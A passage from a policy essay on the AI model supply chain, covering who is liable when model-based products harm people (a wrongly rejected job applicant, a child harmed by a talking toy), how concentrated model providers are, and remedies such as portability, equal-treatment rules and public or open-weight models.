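The site pays OpenAI about $20 a month for the ranking. If it buys nothing else from OpenAI, the limit is $240, less than 2% of the nurse's award. To recover even that, the site would have to show that OpenAI had broken the agreement. A biased score doesn't obviously conflict with the documentation, and OpenAI makes customers solely responsible for checking whether outputs suit their purpose. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but both are hard to prove.

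An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of a legal claim against someone else, and here the indemnities mostly favour the provider. If the nurse sued OpenAI directly, OpenAI could ask the site to pay, because her claim related to the site's application. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to indemnities, so the site could owe OpenAI far more than OpenAI could owe the site. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but Anthropic could argue that it covers a claim about a CV ranking, because a CV is an input.

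The providers' indemnities would help if, say, a publisher claimed that the assistant had copied the publisher's careers guide. But under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the protection for outputs doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with products that OpenAI didn't provide. Taken literally, that could exclude most applications. Anthropic also excludes combinations, but only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. Both exclude some trademark claims. OpenAI also excludes features in preview, so the site would have no indemnity for using OpenAI's Decisions API while it was still a preview.

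Large customers can get better terms. OpenAI's terms for government customers drop the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and remove the limit on OpenAI's liability for injury or death caused by its negligence. A site with ten employees is unlikely to negotiate the same changes. It should buy insurance and check that the policy covers AI, since some insurers have started to exclude it.

The nurse hasn't signed any of these contracts, so they don't limit what she can claim. They only affect which company ends up paying.

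### What European law changes

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to get compensation for harm from defective software. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and a digital service that a product needs to function can count as a component. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

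The directive will rarely help a rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't qualify on their own. The nurse would have a claim only if a defect in the system had caused her one of the covered harms, such as a recognised psychological illness.

It could matter much more to the parents of a child who burns herself after a talking toy explains how to light matches. They could sue the toymaker, the importer if the toymaker is outside the EU, and the model provider if a defect in its component made the toy defective. If several companies are liable, the parents can claim the full amount from any of them. No company can use a contract to limit what it owes the child.

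The parents would also get help with evidence, since the companies hold the records. Once the parents have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the parents have shown to be likely.

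One likely dispute is whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. A model provider could argue that its output is only information. The parents have a good reply, which is that the toy's software was faulty because it failed to block dangerous answers to a child.

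EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law. Until her country does so, an injured person normally can't rely on the directive against a private company. A toy that reached the market before the deadline generally stays under the old rules, but a later software update that substantially modifies it can bring it under the new ones.

The nurse has better options in discrimination and data-protection law. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital has to prove there was none. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a complete refusal to give information could count against the employer.

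The same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A hiring score could plausibly be treated the same way. In 2025 the court added that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. The nurse can also seek compensation for a GDPR breach if she proves that it harmed her.

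The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases like hers, but abandoned it in 2025.

### American cases

*Mobley v. Workday* is the American case closest to the nurse's. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers that used Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let its software do their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. On this reasoning, an American applicant could sue the recruitment site as well as the employer, but it would be harder to argue that OpenAI was the agent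 of a hospital it had never heard of.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to testing a model supplier's liability. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the app's maker and Google, which she said had contributed to the underlying model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker.

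The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question. Google's position was also unusual because Character.AI's founders had worked on similar technology at Google, which later hired them back and licensed their company's models. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a provider whose only link to an app was an API account.

In the privacy case *Ambriz v. Google*, customers of Verizon, Hulu and other companies said Google had illegally used AI to listen to their customer service calls. Google argued that it only provided a tool to those companies. In February 2025 a California judge let the case continue because the customers had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls for its own purposes. A provider may therefore be easier to sue if it is able to use customers' data, even if it promises not to.

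Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company was responsible.

### The My AI investigations

Regulators faced a similar chain with My AI, the chatbot that Snap had built on OpenAI's API, and they went to Snap first.

In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. It had provisionally found that Snap didn't properly assess the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI, before launching it, particularly the risks to users aged 13 to 17. The notice could have led to an order to stop processing British users' data for My AI. Snap then carried out a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a fine or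 a final enforcement notice, but warned other companies to assess such risks before releasing a product.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. The FTC said its investigation had found reason to believe that Snap was breaking or about to break the law. It mentioned alleged risks to young users but didn't publish the complaint. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, opposed the referral and argued that the complaint conflicted with free speech protections. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI. No Justice Department lawsuit had become public by the end of that year.

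It made sense to start with Snap because it had chosen to offer the chatbot to teenagers, controlled their data, and could change or withdraw the product. The ICO could examine whether Snap had assessed the risks without finding out how OpenAI had trained the model. But neither investigation led to compensation for users or settled what OpenAI would owe if the model itself were at fault. In September 2025 the FTC took a broader approach and demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including Snap, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet.

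### Who should pay

One argument for making the model provider liable is that it can usually afford to pay. Liability would also give it a reason to fix faults at the source and to ask new customers what they are building. Most providers didn't ask this when consumer testers posed as toymakers.

OpenAI might also refuse useful customers. The site processes 600,000 applications a year. If one in 100,000 led to a €13,000 award, the awards would total €78,000 a year, more than 300 times what OpenAI earns from the ranking. OpenAI would probably raise its price enormously, demand proof of insurance, or ban hiring uses, as with heavier legal duties.

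Making the developer liable avoids much of this. The site chose the purpose, wrote the prompt and built the filter. It could cover the same €78,000 by charging employers 13 cents more per application, and it would have a strong reason to test the ranking properly. But a small developer may go bankrupt after one large award, or have no assets in the injured person's country. The provider would also have little financial reason to turn away a careless toymaker that paid its bills.

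Under joint liability, the injured person can recover everything from either company, and the companies then divide the cost. This protects her best when one of them can't pay. The provider would screen customers mainly for insurance and financial strength, which would exclude some reckless developers but also careful ones with little money. Jotwell notes that because it is hard to identify one responsible party, there have also been proposals for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, and enterprise liability, which treats the businesses behind a product more like one business.

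*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. That is a fair way to divide a loss between companies. If the filter caused the nurse's rejection, the site should bear nearly all of the loss. If Luna was biased and OpenAI knew, OpenAI should bear most of it, though the site should pay something if it never tested for bias.

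But it would be a bad test to impose on the nurse, because an expert might cost more than the €13,000 she stands to win. She should be able to recover the full amount from the hospital or the site, which could then pursue OpenAI. For that to work, the site needs a real claim against OpenAI when the fault lies in the model. Lawmakers could provide one by making liability caps unenforceable when a provider knew of a relevant fault and didn't tell its customers. OpenAI would then have a reason to disclose such faults, without having to investigate every recruitment site that opens an account.

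## Dependence on a few providers and the proposed remedies

The recruitment site has little bargaining power with OpenAI, partly because it spends little and partly because only a few companies sell models of the same quality, though the exact number depends on what one counts.

### How concentrated the supply is

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) counts the relationships between organisations that public documents report. The researchers started from 36 suppliers of large models and searched Google month by month for news of their deals and partnerships between November 2022 and October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplied, funded or worked with whom. After dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 left. The results seem fairly accurate. Of 50 relationships picked at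 random, 45 were right in every detail the researchers checked, one had the wrong status, and four had sources they couldn't check.

The part of the network that concerns AI models contains 1,204 companies, and the most connected tenth hold 84.6% of the relationships. Cen and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all the shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same concentration. For example, if two companies each have half of a market, the index is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and 1 / 0.5 = 2. The index for AI models is 0.036, so the relationships are as concentrated as if about 28 equal companies shared them.

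That doesn't mean a customer has 28 good suppliers to choose from. A relationship counts the same whether it is worth $20 a month or $20 billion, and it counts again in every month that someone reports it, so Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is counted in all 48 months. The researchers started by searching for 36 organisations by name, which also skews the result, and the 15 organisations with the most relationships are all among them. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

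Shares of spending or usage are closer to what a customer cares about, but the companies that publish them often have a financial interest in the results. The most recent figures are in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by the lead economist at Ramp, which sells payment cards and spending software and can see which AI companies its customers pay. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies about the models in their finished products. a16z, an investor in OpenAI, reports a survey of spending in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*.

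| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of Ramp's business customers that paid each company | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Share of usage in finished business products | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% |
| a16z | Share of large companies' spending on models | OpenAI about 56% |

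Each investor's survey ranks that investor's own portfolio company first. The surveys could both be right, since one measures usage and the other spending. Ramp has less reason to favour either company, but its index has other limits. It measures how many firms pay, not how much they pay, and it leans heavily towards US companies, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out. It also mixes chat subscriptions with API use, and may miss models that firms pay for through their cloud bills. The size of the market is also uncertain. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that four widely cited figures for 2025 differ about 40-fold, mostly because they cover different things.

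Still, usage looks far more concentrated than the relationships do. Menlo's shares give a concentration index of at least 0.21, roughly that of a market split equally among four or five providers. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

Many customers already have a second supplier. In October 2026, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of Ramp's customers, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. Earlier in the year the overlap was 16%, up from 8% a year before (Kharazian, 2026, *Anthropic's breakout month*).

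### Power over price and terms

A provider can raise a customer's costs without changing its list prices. A Ramp economist calculated that one update to an Anthropic model would have tripled the token cost of prompts with images, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). A developer with a fixed-price product would have had to absorb the increase, drop the images or change models.

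Large customers have some power over providers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Firms in that group spend a median of $10,200 per employee a month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. A provider will hear from its largest customers before it changes its terms, but will only notify the median firm of the change.

Anthropic has committed itself to billions of dollars of computing capacity, while its customers can leave at any time, according to the filing for its share sale (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). With such large fixed costs, it can't afford to drive many customers away, but it also has a strong reason to make leaving harder, for example by offering discounts for long commitments.

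Analysts disagree about how hard it now is to leave a provider. Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, calls the cost of switching between rival coding models minimal. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written for investors, argues that Claude Code is built so deeply into companies' systems for testing and releasing software that they wouldn't replace it even for a better model. Both views can be right, because a programmer can try another tool in an afternoon, while a bank whose compliance team has approved one tool may need months to approve the next.

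Changes in market share are limited evidence that customers can switch providers easily. According to Menlo Ventures, OpenAI's share of business usage halved between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, but in a growing market that can happen without any customers leaving. In the year to April 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic quadrupled, while the share paying OpenAI barely changed. Most of Anthropic's new customers in that group had apparently added a supplier or bought AI for the first time.

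### When the supplier is also a rival

More than half of what businesses spent on AI in 2025 went to applications, according to a second report by Menlo Ventures (2025). Providers therefore have good reason to sell applications as well as models. In November 2026 Anthropic launched applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Google and Microsoft both sell Claude through their clouds, and Google has also invested in Anthropic, but both are large enough to protect their own interests.

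A small developer is in a worse position. Suppose a heavy user of a coding tool consumes $150 of tokens a month at list price, and those tokens cost the provider $60 to produce. The provider can sell its own coding tool for $100 a month and keep $40. A small developer that pays list price for the tokens and also charges $100 loses $50 on the same user, so it could go out of business even if its product is better.

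The provider also has information that an ordinary competitor lacks. Even if it never reads a prompt, it can see from its billing records which customers are growing fastest. OpenAI, for example, has announced plans for its own jobs platform. If the recruitment site's bill rises tenfold in a year, OpenAI can infer that answering candidates' questions can make money.

Users may benefit from this competition, at least at first, because they get a cheaper tool. A provider that squeezes its customers also loses their API payments, and developers can switch to a rival. The danger is greatest where one model is clearly best for a task and its maker sells a product for that task, as has happened with coding. Anthropic cut the supply of Claude to a coding tool that its main rival was about to buy.

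### When many applications make the same mistake

Dependence on similar models can also do harm even when every company behaves well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that err at random would pick the same wrong answer only a third of the time.

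Models from the same company or with similar designs shared more mistakes. But larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Adding a second provider therefore helps less against wrong answers than against outages.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will all appear to fail the question in the same way. The best models also make fewer mistakes overall, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as they make up a larger proportion of the total.

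The study also looked at CV screening, where the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a qualified nurse applies to five hospitals, and each hospital's software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same ranking and make the same errors, the probability is 1 in 10. Qualified applicants get an average of 0.5 wrongful rejections each in both cases, but in the second case the rejections all fall on the same 10% of them, who can't find work by applying to the other hospitals.

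Real hospitals would fall somewhere in between, because they use different job descriptions and prompts, and because a model's scores vary between runs. An audit of one hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, so a regulator would have to compare rejections across several employers.

### Whether model APIs are infrastructure

The four criteria set out at the start were that many different uses depend on the service, users rarely notice it, it is hard to replace, and its failures spread.

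Model APIs have a wide range of uses, from talking toys to fraud detection, but engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, according to Kharazian. Customer support accounted for another 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. The first criterion is met, though less fully than the token counts suggest.

The second is the one they meet most clearly. End users rarely know whose model is answering, and the company offering the product may itself get the model through another company. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure, according to an entry in Cen and colleagues' data. The EU's new transparency rules don't require companies to say whose model a chatbot uses.

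Replacement costs vary most. For a simple use such as answering questions about vacancies, a developer can choose from many models. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) found July list prices ranging from $4.25 to $50 per million output tokens. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 21% in one month that autumn. Price cuts probably explain much of the decline, rather than customers moving to cheaper models, because the strongest models' share of spending rose slightly in October. New competitors can also still enter the market. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in the same month.

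Open-weight models limit what providers can charge, even with few users, as long as customers could plausibly switch to them. On 3 December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one on general benchmarks. Few businesses have moved to open models. Of those that pay for AI, 6.4% use the platforms that serve them, and Kharazian, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, thinks this figure overstates their use because the same platforms also sell closed models. Open models give less protection to a company whose agents depend on one provider's tools and stored reasoning.

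Model APIs only partly meet the fourth criterion. Failures spread among one provider's customers, and sometimes across providers, but most so far have been nuisances, unlike a long power cut at a hospital.

Model APIs are therefore hidden and widely used like infrastructure, but most customers can still replace them too easily to justify regulating providers like electricity companies, with controlled prices and a duty to serve everyone. Calling them infrastructure is more apt when a bank relies on one model to approve payments, even if a shop's recipe chatbot calls the same API. Governments should set stricter rules for uses like the bank's and, for the market as a whole, concentrate on keeping it easy to leave a provider.

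### Making it easier to leave

Portability rules would require a provider to hand over all the data a customer has stored with it, such as conversations, files and an agent's memory, in a form that a competitor can read. Companies that sell independent tools, such as Mozilla.ai, want developers to hold this data themselves. A common interface would let the same request work with any provider, and OpenAI has published a shared request format. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025, and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. It isn't yet clear how much of a model API the Act covers.

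The strongest objection is that the most expensive part of switching providers, adjusting and retesting the application for a new model, can't be exported. Providers would also resist handing over a model's private reasoning in readable form, because they fear competitors would train models on it (distillation).

Portability is still worth requiring because the burden is small. It would help most with agents that run for days. A rule could cover an agent's memory and files but exclude its private reasoning.

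### Equal treatment and competition law

Equal-treatment rules would stop a provider from giving its own applications better prices, more capacity or earlier access to new models than it gives competing developers. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman support such rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on the law governing railways and telephone networks.

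The provider of the coding tool above could evade them by charging its own tool the full $150 for tokens and letting the tool report a loss of $50 a month on each heavy user. The company as a whole would still take in $100 from that user and spend only $60. To prevent this, a regulator would have to examine the provider's real costs, which change every few months, or make it sell the tool to another company. A forced sale would work, but it would also end the joint design of models and tools, which seems to improve both.

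A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. It could forbid a provider from refusing or slowing down service to a customer for being a competitor, and require written reasons for any refusal. A provider could still cut off a dangerous customer at once. Some providers would invent safety reasons, but courts can check written reasons.

Competition authorities need no new AI rules to block a merger, forbid an exclusive contract or punish a dominant company for shutting out its competitors. The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that regulators should above all stop a monopoly in models from spreading to the products built on them. Authorities can sometimes move quickly, as in December 2025, when Italy's competition authority ordered Meta, which has its own chatbot, to suspend terms that would have kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp.

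Dominance would be much harder to show for a model provider than it was for WhatsApp, though. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose from below 1% in mid-2023 to 34.4% in April 2026, so a case opened in 2023 against OpenAI, then the market leader, might have reached court after it had lost the lead. Providers' ties with their investors can also fall outside merger law. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it found that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI.

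Authorities should probably focus less on naming a dominant provider and more on watching for particular conduct, such as a contract that forbids a cloud company to sell a competitor's models. A contract like that can do damage even when the provider imposing it has only 30% of the market.

### Public models and open weights

A government could also pay for a model and offer it as a public service, much as some countries run a public broadcaster alongside private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman favour such public options. Switzerland has built part of one. In September 2025, two of its technical universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, together with its training data and methods.

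A public model gives courts, schools and small firms a fallback if a foreign company or government cuts them off. It can also cover languages that earn private companies little. The main objection is that it would cost a great deal and still trail the best models, so the people it is meant for might not use it. It would also need chips, and in Cen and colleagues' data, relationships in computing hardware are even more concentrated than those in models, equivalent to about 18 companies with equal shares. A country that builds its own model to avoid depending on OpenAI may end up depending on Nvidia.

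Supporting open-weight models that others have built would be cheaper. Governments can give the makers computing time, exempt them from some paperwork, as the EU AI Act does, or buy from companies that host the models. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also backed open models. Competition between hosts limits the price, and no maker can withdraw a version that people have already downloaded.

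That permanence is also the strongest objection, because nobody can recall a model that turns out to help people attack hospitals' computers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which gives hospitals little time to prepare. Users of open models also still depend on the developer for improvements. The maker of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December, could stop publishing new weights, leaving its customers with an old model that nobody improves.

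Both objections are much weaker for models well below the frontier. The recruitment site can explain how long an employer takes to decide without using a model capable of breaking into a network. Public money would do the most good if spent on small and medium models that are safe to release, and on hosting that schools and small firms can afford.

### How a policy can hurt the firms in the middle

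A policy that helps consumers can also shift profit from developers to their model provider. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of one provider and two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants. Both firms fine-tune the provider's model on their own data and sell the result.

The provider moves first and sets two prices, *f* for each unit of fine-tuning data and *m* for each use of the finished model. Each firm then decides how much data *V* to use. More data raises the quality *q* of its product, which equals the quality of the original model plus *V*. Finally the firms set their own prices *p*, and consumers choose. Demand for the first firm's product is

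*d*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ + *q*₁ − *a*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *b*(*q*₁ − *q*₂),

where *a* measures how readily customers move to the cheaper product and *b* how readily they move to the better one. The firm's profit is

(*p*₁ − *m*)*d*₁ − *fV*₁ − *cV*₁²,

where the last term is the cost of preparing the data. The provider has a similar cost, *kV*², for the computing.

Three kinds of policy change these numbers. Clear price labels raise *a*, honest information about quality raises *b*, and a subsidy for computing lowers *k*. As an illustration, take a starting point where *a* and *b* are both 1, *c* and *k* are both 2, and the original model's quality is 0. Solving the equations gives these changes:

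| Policy | Consumers' benefit | Provider's profit | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition doubles (*a* = 2) | +21% | +10% | −14% |
| Quality competition doubles (*b* = 2) | +11% | +6% | −12% |
| Subsidy covers 30% of computing costs | +3% | +1% | +1% |

The provider gains under each of these policies. Only the subsidy helps the firms, and it costs the public about one and a half times what consumers gain from it.

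Other values give different results, and Qian and colleagues worked out which results hold generally. More quality competition always benefits consumers and the provider and hurts the firms, because the firms buy more fine-tuning and the provider charges more for it. The effects of more price competition depend on the values. If the firms compete hard on quality but hardly at all on price, a little more price competition can leave everyone better off. With *b* = 3, *c* = 7 and *k* = 1, raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.5 increases each firm's profit by about 2%, because the provider cuts its fine-tuning price by more than a third to keep them buying.

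Price competition can also hurt consumers. When data preparation and computing are cheap, firms forced to cut prices also cut back on fine-tuning, and consumers lose more from the drop in quality than they save. Subsidies are worth their cost only when these inputs are cheap and the subsidies aren't too generous. They can also reduce the firms' profits when computing is very expensive. The study's closing recommendation to subsidize fields such as healthcare, where data is costly to prepare, therefore contradicts its own propositions.

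The model's assumptions make it unsuitable for testing several of the remedies above. It has only one provider, so firms can't switch, and the model can't be used to study the effects of portability. It can't be used to study equal treatment either, because the provider has no application of its own to favour. The model also assumes that every firm fine-tunes, whereas the recruitment site, like many API customers, only writes prompts.

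The result about quality competition probably extends beyond fine-tuning, because better products usually need more of the provider's service. If a regulator made recruitment sites publish how accurate their rankings were, employers could choose the more accurate sites, and fewer nurses would miss interviews because of a faulty filter. Each site would also have to spend more on testing and perhaps on a stronger model, and much of that spending would go to companies like OpenAI.
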